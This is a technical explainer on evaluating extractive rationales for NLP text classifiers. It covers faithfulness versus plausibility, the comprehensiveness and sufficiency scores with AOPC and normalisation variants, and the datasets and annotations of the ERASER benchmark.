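# Comprehensiveness and sufficiency: testing extractive rationales in natural language processing

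## What is an extractive rationale, and when is it faithful?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Many NLP systems are classifiers, programs that assign a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The strongest classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's parameters why it classified a particular review as negative. An extractive rationale is a set of words, phrases or sentences copied from the text and offered as the reason for the prediction. Researchers test such rationales mainly by erasure, which means removing either the rationale or everything else from the text and measuring how much the prediction changes. Comprehensiveness measures the change when the rationale is removed, and sufficiency measures the change when only the rationale is kept.

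In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) gave a neural classifier a film review that concludes "what a waste of time". The classifier put the probability of "positive" at 0.01. The paper prints the review twice, with "waste" highlighted in one copy and "was" in the other. The first highlight shows internal weights that the network computed. Jain and Wallace produced the second by searching for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but still left the output at 0.01. Most people would accept "waste" as the reason and reject "was", but the output is the same in both cases, so it gives no grounds for preferring either.

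A classifier receives a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It computes a probability between 0 and 1 for each class and predicts the class with the highest probability. An erasure test tracks the probability of the predicted class. If a classifier with two classes gives "positive" a probability of 0.01, it predicts "negative", and the test tracks the 0.99 for "negative". A mask is a list with a one for every token to keep and a zero for every token to hide. For the words "what a waste of time", the mask 0 0 1 0 0 selects "waste". The selected tokens form the rationale, and the remaining tokens form its complement.

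### Faithful and plausible

People find the highlight on "waste" convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this property plausibility and distinguish it from faithfulness. By their definition, a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They complain that many authors conflate the two or never state which one they are after. Rereading the review can't show whether the highlight is faithful, because that depends on what happened inside the network.

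Film reviews are another case where the two probably differ. Reviewers on the film site IMDb often include a score such as 4/10 in their text. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) describes a procedure that makes small edits to a text until the classifier changes its prediction. To get a positive prediction, the edits removed low scores and inserted high ones more often than the frequency of those tokens would predict, and they did the reverse to get a negative prediction. One edited review was classified as negative although its wording was overwhelmingly positive. The paper concludes that the classifier may ignore the prose when a score is present. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) gives the same account of IMDb classifiers and notes that changing the score in a review often flips the predicted label.

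Suppose a sentiment classifier labels a film review negative because it ends in "3/10", but the rationale given for the label highlights "dull" and "wooden acting". The rationale is plausible because readers would judge the film by those words, but it is unfaithful because the classifier relied on the score. It also hides that reliance, which will matter when the classifier is used on reviews without scores.

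In an example with higher stakes than film reviews, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a predicted risk of reoffending with an explanation, and who takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case, presumably worse than one that looks wrong and puts the judge on guard.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without reflecting how the model reached its predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that displays its explanations as heat maps, in which stronger colour means greater importance. The system colours random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users come to trust the predictions with sensible-looking heat maps and make better decisions as a result, even though the coloured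 tokens had nothing to do with the predictions. The example is contrived, but it shows that usefulness and faithfulness need separate evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule human judgement out of faithfulness tests altogether, arguing that people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) measured both faithfulness and plausibility for a model that predicts what one party in a sentence feels about another. To measure faithfulness, they hid one word at a time, found the word whose absence lowered the model's confidence most, and recorded its position in the model's own ranking of words. To measure plausibility, they used words that annotators had marked and, where the marked passages were long, asked crowd workers to compare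 two visualisations. On one task, the model performed reasonably well, but its ranking did not concentrate on the words that its predictions depended on.

### From annotators' highlights to benchmark scores

In this literature, "rationale" first meant a person's reason. For *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had annotators mark the phrases in film reviews that indicated whether someone should see the film. One of the three annotators marked 1,800 reviews, averaging between eight and nine phrases per review. The researchers then made contrast examples, copies of a review with a marked phrase deleted, and reasoned that a good classifier ought to be less sure of the copy than of the original. They used this idea to train a classifier rather than to explain a finished one, but comprehensiveness now uses the same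 operation of removing the supposed evidence and checking whether confidence falls.

Zaidan and colleagues also noted that deleting a phrase can leave an ungrammatical sentence. This did not affect their own classifier, which recorded only which words occurred in a review. For systems that analyse grammar, they suggested replacing each hidden word with a placeholder token. The difficulty has grown with modern neural networks. These are sensitive to word order and context, so neither deletion nor a placeholder is obviously harmless.

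*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) moved from the annotator's reasons to the model's. One part of its model selects words and another predicts from the selected words, and both are trained without human highlights. A rationale in this paper must consist of short, coherent pieces of text and be enough on its own to produce nearly the same prediction as the full text. In one example, the rationale for a beer review's five-star appearance rating is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

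Sufficiency alone is a weak requirement when a text contains several pieces of evidence for the same label. If a review calls a film dull, badly acted and far too long, any one of these complaints may be enough for a negative prediction. The rationale "dull" is then sufficient, even though the model would make the same prediction without that word. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) therefore added comprehensiveness, the condition that the rest of the text should be clearly less informative about the correct label than the rationale. It also kept a limit on the rationale's length, because the whole text is always sufficient for its own prediction. In one of its examples, a harsh review of a cloudy beer, a model of the 2016 design selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and two instances of "no". A model trained with the added condition selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross"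 and "no lacing" (lacing is the foam that clings to the glass), which is closer to what a reader would call the evidence.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human highlights, turned the two conditions into scores for models. The comprehensiveness score is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the rationale is removed, so higher is better. The sufficiency score is the fall when only the rationale remains, so lower is better. The benchmark measures agreement with human highlights separately, as evidence of plausibility.

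The conditions in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* concern how much information a set of words contains about the correct label. The benchmark scores concern the output of one particular model, whether or not that output is correct. For the classifier that relies on "3/10", a rationale containing only "3/10" could do very well on both benchmark scores, even though a human reader would point to the prose. This is appropriate for a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that such a test must not depend on correct labels, because wrong predictions need explaining just as much as right ones.

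### Two sources of rationales

Rationales reach these tests by two routes. One starts from a classifier that has finished training and applies an attribution method, a procedure that gives every input token an importance score. Four such methods recur throughout the literature:

- **Attention** is a component of the network itself. It computes a weight for each position in the text, with all the weights summing to one, and passes on a weighted average of the network's internal vectors at those positions. The weights double as importance scores.
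- **Gradients** measure how quickly the output would change if one altered a token's numerical representation very slightly.
- **Integrated Gradients** accumulates gradients along a path from a blank baseline input to the real one and multiplies them by the difference between the two inputs. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the two outputs.
- **LIME** makes many altered copies of the text, records the classifier's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's coefficients are the scores.

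Attention takes the least extra computation of these, since the network has already computed the weights, but its scores are also the easiest to misread. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that the internal vector at a given position may contain information from any other token in the text, so a large weight at the position of "waste" doesn't necessarily mean that the prediction depends on that word.

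Turning token scores into a rationale requires a rule for choosing which tokens to keep. DeYoung and colleagues take the highest-scoring tokens, up to the average length of the human highlights in the dataset. Jain and colleagues try both that kind of selection and the unbroken run of tokens with the highest total score. The same scores can therefore yield either scattered words or a phrase, so an erasure test evaluates the scores and the selection rule together.

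The other route is a select-then-predict model, which Lei and colleagues introduced. A selector reads the text and produces a mask, and a predictor receives only the tokens that the mask keeps. Jain and colleagues describe the resulting rationales as faithful by construction. DeYoung and colleagues agree, and for these models they report only agreement with human highlights. However, researchers had once considered attention inherently interpretable too. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim like any other, and argue that explanations described this way should face the same tests as the rest.

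The construction guarantees that no word outside the rationale reached the predictor, a guarantee that no attribution method offers. But the selector read the whole text before choosing the rationale, and the guarantee doesn't explain why it chose those words.

### A matter of degree

So far, "faithful" has had two slightly different meanings. Jacovi and Goldberg require an explanation to reflect the model's reasoning process, while Jain and colleagues require it to reflect the information the model actually used. An extractive rationale is only a list of words, so it can hardly meet more than the second standard. Deleting "waste" might show that the prediction depends on that word, but not whether the network registered the phrase "waste of time" or merely a word that is common in bad reviews. From here on, a rationale is therefore called faithful if it reflects what the model used to reach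 its prediction.

Testing even this weaker standard requires assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that erasure tests assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently, though they do not necessarily endorse this assumption themselves. In "not bad", for example, the effect of each word depends on the other, so the two words do not contribute independently.

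The dispute over "waste" and "was" depends on a different assumption, that similar decisions on similar inputs should receive similar explanations. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the 0.01, so highlighting the attended words is misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention was only ever meant to offer one of several possible explanations. The IMDb reviews in these experiments average 179 tokens, and a two-class prediction is a single number, so many different weightings of the tokens will produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that Jain and Wallace had inserted the new weights by hand, review by review, without showing that any trained model would produce them. This reply weakens the argument that highlights are unfaithful if different ones can accompany the same prediction,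 but it does not show that the network relied on "waste".

Jacovi and Goldberg think that disputes of this form will keep producing negative results as long as faithfulness is an all-or-nothing property. An explanation is simpler than the model it explains and so loses information. The two must therefore diverge on some inputs, and a determined critic will find them. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking instead whether a method is faithful enough to be useful, and they suggest two ways of grading this. A method might be adequate for some models and tasks, such as film reviews, but inadequate for others, such as question answering. Or it might be trustworthy for certain inputs, perhaps only for a single prediction, without being reliable in general. They leave the problem of making either idea precise as a challenge to the field.

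Comprehensiveness and sufficiency fit this proposal reasonably well, because both are continuous quantities that can be computed for a single prediction or averaged over a dataset. But they have no threshold, and a fall of 0.2 in probability may be large for one classifier and ordinary for another. DeYoung and colleagues therefore report each method's scores alongside the scores for the same model when token importance is assigned at random.

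## How are comprehensiveness and sufficiency computed?

Both scores come from running the same classifier on three texts: the full text, the text without the rationale, and the rationale alone. Let x be the full text, r the rationale, and m(x) the probability that the classifier gives to the class it predicts for x. DeYoung and colleagues define the scores as follows:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

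sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

All the terms use the probability of the class that the classifier predicts for the full input. If it labels a full review negative and the shortened review positive, the terms still use the probability of "negative". "Without r" can mean that the tokens in r are deleted or replaced with placeholders, and the choice affects the results.

Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for a review that contains the word "dull", 0.35 for the review without "dull", and 0.85 for "dull" alone. The rationale "dull" then has a good comprehensiveness score, 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and a good sufficiency score, 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05.

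Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the classifier became more confident in its original prediction after the rationale was removed, which is strange if the rationale was the reason for that prediction. Negative sufficiency means that the classifier was more confident in the prediction when given only the rationale than when given the full text. This is easier to understand, because a rationale may leave out evidence against the prediction, such as praise for the photography in a review that condemns the film.

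Researchers differ on whether a negative sufficiency score should count as better than zero. DeYoung and colleagues keep negative values. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, count them as zero, reasoning that a rationale can't be more than fully sufficient. The code of ferret, a software library for evaluating explanations, lists 0 as the best possible sufficiency score but still includes negative values in its averages.

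### Words that repeat or depend on each other

Suppose the review also contains "tedious", which carries the same evidence as "dull". The classifier still gives the full review 0.90, but removing "dull" leaves 0.88, so comprehensiveness falls from 0.55 to 0.02. Sufficiency is still 0.05, because "dull" alone still produces 0.85. The low comprehensiveness correctly indicates that the rationale is missing some of the evidence, but it doesn't show that "dull" had no influence on the prediction. If the rationale included both words, comprehensiveness would rise again.

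Carton and colleagues found a case like this in a Wikipedia editor's comment that contained two insults. The human rationale included only the first. The classifier was as confident when given the rationale alone as when given the whole comment, but removing the rationale lowered the probability of "personal attack" by only 0.001.

Long texts probably contain a lot of repeated evidence. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) used the highest-scoring 10% of tokens as the rationale. On film reviews, the classifier's average confidence was 85.8% when it received only the rationale and 77.7% when it received only the remaining tokens. Confidence could also stay high without the rationale because the rationale was poorly chosen, but reviewers do tend to state their verdict more than once.

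Words that matter only in combination cause a different problem. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for "The film is not bad". It gives 0.05 to any version that contains "bad" without "not", and an undecided 0.50 to any version without "bad". Three possible rationales then have these scores:

| Rationale | m(x without r) | m(r) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
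| "not" | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| "bad" | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| "not bad" | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Most people would choose "not bad" as the rationale, and it has the best sufficiency score. But "not" alone has more than twice the comprehensiveness of "not bad". Removing "not" turns the sentence into a complaint, whereas removing "not bad" leaves a sentence with no opinion. High comprehensiveness can therefore result from a change in what the remaining words mean, as well as from a loss of evidence.

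The two scores rank "not" and "not bad" in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two measures rank-non-equivalent if such a reversal is possible for some model and input, and they prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency meet this definition. Reporting only one of them can therefore change which explanation appears more faithful. Even the pair together is ambiguous, since most combinations have more than one possible cause:

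| Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency score | What the combination can mean |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The rationale contains most of the evidence for the class, and the rest of the text contains little. |
| Low | Low | Other words carry the same evidence, or the classifier favours this class whatever the text contains. |
| High | High | The prediction depends on the rationale, but the rationale works only in combination with other words. |
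| Low | High | The rationale has little to do with the prediction, or it is a small part of evidence spread over many words. |

Carton and colleagues give an example of a classifier that favours one class. The comment "makes sense . have a good one" contains no personal attack, so the annotators highlighted nothing. Because the classifier predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, its confidence in that class fell by only 0.029 when it received this empty rationale instead of the full comment. The rationale therefore scored almost perfectly on sufficiency.

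In another example from Carton and colleagues, a classifier had to decide how the claim that a man is lying down relates to a sentence in which he sits on a couch. The human highlights had a comprehensiveness of 0.999 and a sufficiency score of 0.998. Carton and colleagues count this as a failure of the metric, because the highlighted words should have been enough and the classifier had not learned the rule that makes them so. But the result is correct as a test of faithfulness, since this classifier did need other words.

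### From importance scores to AOPC

*ERASER* keeps the top k tokens of each text as the rationale and sets k to the average length of the human highlights, so every rationale in a dataset has the same length. If that average is ten tokens, the comprehensiveness test removes the ten highest-scoring tokens from every text, regardless of how much evidence the text contains. The scores apply only to that value of k.

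DeYoung and colleagues therefore also average the scores over several rationale lengths. *ERASER* uses the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. They call the average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). They adapted it from work on image classifiers, in which researchers removed regions of an image in order of importance and tracked the output.

Suppose that removing these five sets of tokens lowers the probability by 0.02, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.55. The published formula adds a sixth term for a rationale of length zero. Removing nothing changes nothing, so this term is 0:

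AOPC = (0 + 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.40 + 0.55) / 6 = 1.32 / 6 = 0.22

If removing the top 1% of tokens had caused the full fall of 0.55 and removing more had changed nothing, the AOPC would have been 2.75 / 6, or about 0.46. So a method gets a higher AOPC when it ranks the decisive tokens at the very top.

Some released code omits the zero-length term. For example, ferret's code takes a plain average over the lengths the user requests, so the same five falls give 1.32 / 5 = 0.264. It also skips a length if the selected tokens are the same as before, which matters for short texts. In e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in *ERASER*, the average text has 16 tokens, and both 1% and 5% of 16 are less than one token.

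For comprehensiveness, the zero-length term lowers every score by a sixth and doesn't change the ranking of methods. For sufficiency, DeYoung and colleagues write only that the definition is analogous, which makes a zero-length rationale an empty text. If the classifier gives 0.90 to the full text and 0.50 to an empty one, the zero-length term is 0.40 instead of 0. Methods tested on the same classifier and the same lengths keep their order, but AOPC figures from different programs may not be comparable.

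### Limits on the scores

Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness eliminates m(x):

comprehensiveness − sufficiency = m(r) − m(x without r)

For the review with "dull" as its only evidence, both sides equal 0.50. The right-hand side is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1. It reaches 1 only if the classifier gives the class a probability of 1 from the rationale alone and 0 from the rest of the text. Hsia and colleagues derive the same limit, but they reverse the sign of sufficiency, so theirs is a limit on the sum of the two scores.

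The limits on each score depend on the classifier's original confidence. If m(x) = c, both scores must lie between c − 1 and c. The best possible comprehensiveness is c, and the best possible sufficiency is c − 1. For a two-class classifier that is 99% confident, the best possible values are 0.99 for comprehensiveness and −0.01 for sufficiency. At 55% confidence, they are 0.55 and −0.45. Lower confidence therefore limits comprehensiveness and leaves more room for a good sufficiency score, regardless of the rationale's quality.

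### Why the scores need a random baseline

Classifiers also differ in how much confidence they lose when words are removed, regardless of which words. This loss is reflected in the AOPC scores that DeYoung and colleagues report for random token importance, averaged over ten runs. Random rationales had a sufficiency score of 0.330 on film reviews and 0.487 on e-SNLI, where the texts are much shorter. A sufficiency score of 0.40 is therefore worse than chance on the film reviews but better than chance on e-SNLI. The baseline is needed to see that attention, which scored 0.583 on e-SNLI, did worse than random selection.

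The baseline can also show that a classifier is unsuitable for the test. On a dataset of questions about clinical trials, the classifier performed poorly, and random rationales had a comprehensiveness of −0.001 and a sufficiency score of −0.026. The classifier's output hardly depended on which words it received, so the near-zero sufficiency score, which would normally be excellent, is not evidence that the rationales were good. DeYoung and colleagues observe that when models perform poorly, the scores of different attribution methods tend to differ only slightly.

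A random baseline helps compare methods on the same classifier, but it doesn't make the scores of different classifiers comparable. Carton and colleagues tested the same human rationales on several classifiers, of which RoBERTa, a large pretrained neural network, was the most accurate. On five of six datasets, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, two older and simpler classifiers. Since the rationales were identical, the difference must have come from the classifiers.

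Carton and colleagues also tracked RoBERTa's scores during training and found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency sometimes kept fluctuating after accuracy had levelled off. Most of the fluctuations were small, but they could still change which of two methods or models scored better in a close comparison.

### Normalising by the empty text

To correct for such differences, Carton and colleagues measure how far the predicted class's probability falls when the classifier receives an empty text. They call this the null difference:

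null difference = m(x) − m(empty text)

They count negative differences as zero and divide comprehensiveness by the null difference. Their sufficiency score has the opposite sign from *ERASER*'s, but after conversion the same division applies. They then limit the results to the range from 0 to 1. If the classifier from the "dull" example gives an empty text 0.25, the null difference is 0.65, and the scores of 0.55 and 0.05 become about 0.85 and 0.08. Removing the rationale therefore lowers the confidence that the classifier gained from the text by 85%, and keeping only the rationale lowers it by 8%.

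This procedure also removes the odd advantage of "not" over "not bad". An empty text gets 0.50 in that example, so the null difference is 0.40. The comprehensiveness of "not" becomes 0.85 / 0.40, which is capped at 1, and the comprehensiveness of "not bad" is also 1. The full phrase then scores better overall because its sufficiency is 0, compared with 1 for "not".

After normalisation, the rationales for "no attack" in the Wikipedia comments were barely more informative than an empty text, although their raw sufficiency had looked high. In the fact-checking dataset FEVER, rationales for refuted claims had appeared more comprehensive than those for supported claims. Normalisation evened out the scores, so Carton and colleagues attribute the original gap to the classifier's bias towards one class. Similar gaps remained in the film reviews and a reading-comprehension dataset, and this kind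 of bias can't explain them.

Normalisation works badly when the null difference is close to zero. For the comment "makes sense . have a good one", the null difference was 0.029, so a change of 0.01 in the classifier's output would alter a normalised score by about a third. If the classifier is as confident about an empty text as about the full one, the null difference is zero and the normalised score cannot be calculated.

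### Normalising by the best and worst orderings

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, found a source of variation that can't be detected from the empty text. Their version of AOPC removes tokens one at a time until none remain and averages the fall in the model's output over all the steps. Removing the most important tokens first gives comprehensiveness, and removing the least important first gives sufficiency.

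Two simple models each add up four weighted inputs. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. When every input is 1, the weights are a perfectly faithful attribution. Removing the first model's inputs one after another, from the largest weight to the smallest, lowers its output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1. The average of these falls, 0.75, is its comprehensiveness score. The second model scores better on both comprehensiveness, at 0.90, and sufficiency, at 0.35 against 0.50. Both attributions are perfect, so the second model scores better only because it relies on fewer inputs.

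Edin and colleagues then constructed two models from pairs of inputs. In the first, either input of a pair is enough, as with "dull" and "tedious". In the second, both inputs are necessary, as with "not bad". They tried every order of removal to find the best possible scores:

| Model | Best possible comprehensiveness | Best possible sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Either input is enough | 0.60 | 0.325 |
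| Both inputs are necessary | 0.925 | 0.65 |

Redundant evidence therefore limits comprehensiveness even for the best possible explanation, and evidence that works only in combination limits sufficiency. Dividing by the null difference would not correct this, because all four models output 1 for the full input and 0 for the empty one, so the null difference is always 1.

Edin and colleagues instead find the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal can produce for a given model and text. They then rescale the observed score:

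normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

For the best possible order, comprehensiveness is then 1 and sufficiency is 0. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one neural classifier and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first classifier but poor for the second.

An exact search has to try every order of the tokens, and a text of only 12 tokens has about 479 million orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the orders one token at a time and keeps only the few most promising at each step. Keeping five was enough for most of their datasets, but a dataset of news articles required 1,000. Even when keeping only five, the search took about ten minutes on a text of 512 tokens.

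They applied the method to twelve public classifiers and eight attribution methods, and used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the rankings before and after normalisation. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 for attribution methods and from 0.25 to 1 for classifiers. On longer Yelp reviews, the classifiers' comprehensiveness rankings were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation for sufficiency was only 0.47.

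Raw AOPC is therefore reasonably safe for comparing attribution methods on one classifier, at least for the models and datasets in this experiment, but unsafe for claiming that one classifier has more faithful explanations than another. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared raw scores across models, and suggest those studies' conclusions may need checking.

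Large differences between classifiers remained after normalisation. With the best attribution method, normalised comprehensiveness on the longer Yelp reviews was 0.75 for one classifier trained on IMDb reviews and 0.44 for another. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second classifier combines words in ways that attribution methods assume don't occur, but haven't tested this.

### Soft scores

Even with normalisation, each token is either present or absent. A token with an importance score of 0.9 is therefore handled the same way as one with a score of 0.3 if the rationale includes both. Zhao and Aletras (2023) avoid this with soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which perturb every token to a degree that depends on its importance.

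A neural network receives each token as a list of numbers, and the soft test randomly sets some of those numbers to zero. To measure sufficiency, it keeps each number with a probability equal to the token's importance, on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure comprehensiveness, it sets each number to zero with that probability. A token with an importance of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its numbers when sufficiency is measured and loses about 80% when comprehensiveness is measured. The test then compares the classifier's output with the original prediction, as before.

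This removes the need to choose k, but it makes the size of the importance scores matter as well as their order. Two methods can rank all the tokens identically and still get different soft scores because one spreads importance more evenly. The result also depends on how researchers convert raw importance scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

Hard and soft scores can rank the same classifiers in opposite orders. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, report both scores for classifiers that detect offensive comments in Portuguese, with rationales taken from attention. One classifier learned from words that most annotators had marked. Another, trained by a different procedure, learned from words that any annotator had marked. The first had the higher hard comprehensiveness score (0.454 against 0.218) but the lower soft one (0.430 against 0.606). The order of the sufficiency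 scores also reversed. Because the two classifiers differ, and the comparison doesn't correct for each one's limits, the reversal doesn't show whether hard or soft scores are more accurate.

### A general form for faithfulness tests

Shanklin and colleagues describe a general form that covers many faithfulness tests, including comprehensiveness. A test in this form has three parts:

- a set of altered inputs to compare with the original, or a rule for drawing them at random;
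- a rule for judging whether the model's response to each altered input supports the explanation;
- a way of combining the judgements into one number.

Comprehensiveness uses one altered input, the text without the rationale, and a larger fall in probability indicates a better explanation. Sufficiency uses the rationale alone, and a smaller fall indicates a better explanation. AOPC averages the fall over several altered texts. A soft score draws the altered inputs at random. The general form applies only to a fixed model, so it excludes tests that retrain the model.

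Shanklin and colleagues argue that the requirement to represent a model's behaviour accurately leaves all three parts open. Two scores can therefore disagree without either being a faulty measurement, and whoever uses a test has to justify its parts by the purpose of the explanation. Their case study concerns lenders in the United States, who must tell applicants the principal reasons for refusing them credit. Suppose an applicant has a missed payment and a large debt, either of which would have been enough for a refusal. Removing only one would not change the decision, so each would have a comprehensiveness close to zero on its own, even though the applicant would need to know about both.

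## What does the ERASER benchmark contain?

ERASER, short for Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning, contains seven datasets that DeYoung and colleagues converted to one format. The datasets include texts in which people have highlighted the evidence. These highlights are needed to check whether a rationale is plausible, whereas calculating comprehensiveness and sufficiency requires only a classifier and some texts. Researchers had collected such highlights before ERASER, but they used different datasets and measures, which made their methods hard to compare.

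| Dataset | Task | Examples (nearest hundred) | Average tokens per text | What annotators marked (average length) | All evidence marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome | 9,900 | 4,761 | Passages of any length (39 tokens) | Only in a re-annotated subset |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a Wikipedia article | 10,700 | 3,583 | One passage (110 tokens) | Only in a re-annotated subset |
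| Movie Reviews | Classify a review as positive or negative | 2,000 | 774 | Phrases (8 tokens) | Only in the re-annotated test set |
| FEVER | Decide whether a source text supports or refutes a claim | 110,200 | 327 | Sentences (31 tokens) | More or less, but disputed |
| MultiRC | Decide whether a proposed answer to a question about a text is true | 32,100 | 303 | Sentences (22 tokens) | More or less |
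| CoS-E | Choose one of five answers to a common-sense question | 10,900 | 28 | Words or phrases (7 tokens) | More or less |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 568,900 | 16 | Words (2 tokens) | More or less, but disputed |

The longest texts are on average about 300 times as long as the shortest. BERT, the pretrained neural network in most of ERASER's baseline models, can process at most 512 tokens. DeYoung and colleagues therefore could not run their BERT-based attribution baseline on Evidence Inference or BoolQ and used an older way of representing words instead.

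Some datasets also needed substantial preparation. DeYoung and colleagues dropped FEVER's third class, which covered claims that the sources neither support nor refute. BoolQ's creators had not kept the Wikipedia articles from which they took their passages, so DeYoung and colleagues searched a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia for the closest match and discarded questions without a good one. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) point out in *Teach Me to Explain* that MultiRC's creators originally collected its highlights to check that each question required information from several sentences.

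### Enough evidence and all the evidence

Annotators asked to justify a label usually stop once they have marked enough evidence. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a text that contains the word "great" more than once. Highlighting one occurrence is a valid justification, but a model might just as reasonably use another, and its rationale would then get no credit for matching the human highlight. A model that selected every occurrence would get credit for the marked one but lose points for the rest.

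DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid for new, exhaustive highlights on parts of three datasets. Two fluent English speakers marked the 200 film reviews in the test set, at about five minutes per review. Four medical professionals marked 125 articles from Evidence Inference, at an average of 31 minutes per article. For BoolQ, three crowd workers marked each of 199 texts. They earned $1.50 per text, but each text took 21 minutes on average, and DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge that the pay was lower than intended.

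Exhaustive marking greatly increased the share of text highlighted. In the validation data for Movie Reviews, the original highlights cover about 7% of the text and the exhaustive ones 19%. In Evidence Inference, the share rises from 1.4% to 4.5%. The comparison is rough because fewer texts have exhaustive highlights.

DeYoung and colleagues considered the original highlights in the other four datasets more or less exhaustive. Wiegreffe and Marasović disagree about e-SNLI, whose annotators could mark words only in the second sentence when neither sentence followed from or contradicted the other. Its creators also accepted a single piece of evidence for a contradiction. Carton and colleagues expected FEVER's highlights to be incomplete. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that a general description of how a dataset was made is a poor basis for judging whether its highlights are exhaustive.

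### How closely the annotators agreed

Most tokens in a long text are not evidence, so two people who mark words at random will still agree about most of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators agree on 90% of tokens and chance alone would produce 80% agreement, kappa is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

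| Dataset | Kappa | Whose highlights | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.618 | Three crowd workers | 199 |
| CoS-E | 0.619 | ERASER's researchers and the original annotators | 100 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.712 | Two hired annotators | 96 |
| MultiRC | 0.728 | ERASER's researchers and the original annotators | 99 |
| e-SNLI | 0.743 | Three original annotators | 9,807 |
| FEVER | 0.854 | ERASER's researchers and the original annotators | 24 |

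DeYoung and colleagues describe all these values as substantial agreement or better, but the highest comes from only 24 documents. For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, they compared each annotator with the majority vote, which includes that annotator's own vote. This probably makes agreement look higher than a comparison between independent annotators would. Evidence Inference has no agreement figure because only one expert marked each article.

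The published documentation is also incomplete. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, found that DeYoung and colleagues had reported the qualifications and pay of the annotators they hired, but not the detailed instructions they gave them. For the other four datasets, Chiang and Lee found instructions but little information about the annotators. The missing instructions matter because instruction wording affected which words people highlighted in Chiang and Lee's own experiments.

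### Scoring the overlap

ERASER has two scores for models that select a definite set of tokens. Suppose an annotator highlights "dull and lifeless" and "a waste of time" in a film review, and a model selects "dull and lifeless film" and "waste".

Intersection-over-union (IOU) divides the number of tokens that two spans share by the number that they cover together. "Dull and lifeless film" shares three tokens with the first human highlight, and together they cover four, so the IOU is 0.75. For "waste" and "a waste of time", it is 1/4, or 0.25. ERASER counts a span as a match if its IOU with a human highlight exceeds 0.5, so the model has one match. Its precision, the share of its own spans that match, is 1/2. Its recall, the share of human spans that it found, is also 1/2. F1 combines the two:

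F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The IOU F1 is therefore 0.5. Token F1 compares individual tokens instead of spans. Four of the model's five tokens are in the human highlights, which contain seven tokens, so precision is 4/5, recall is 4/7 and token F1 is 0.67. If the model had selected "waste of time" instead of "waste", both its spans would have matched, raising IOU F1 to 1 but token F1 only to 0.86.

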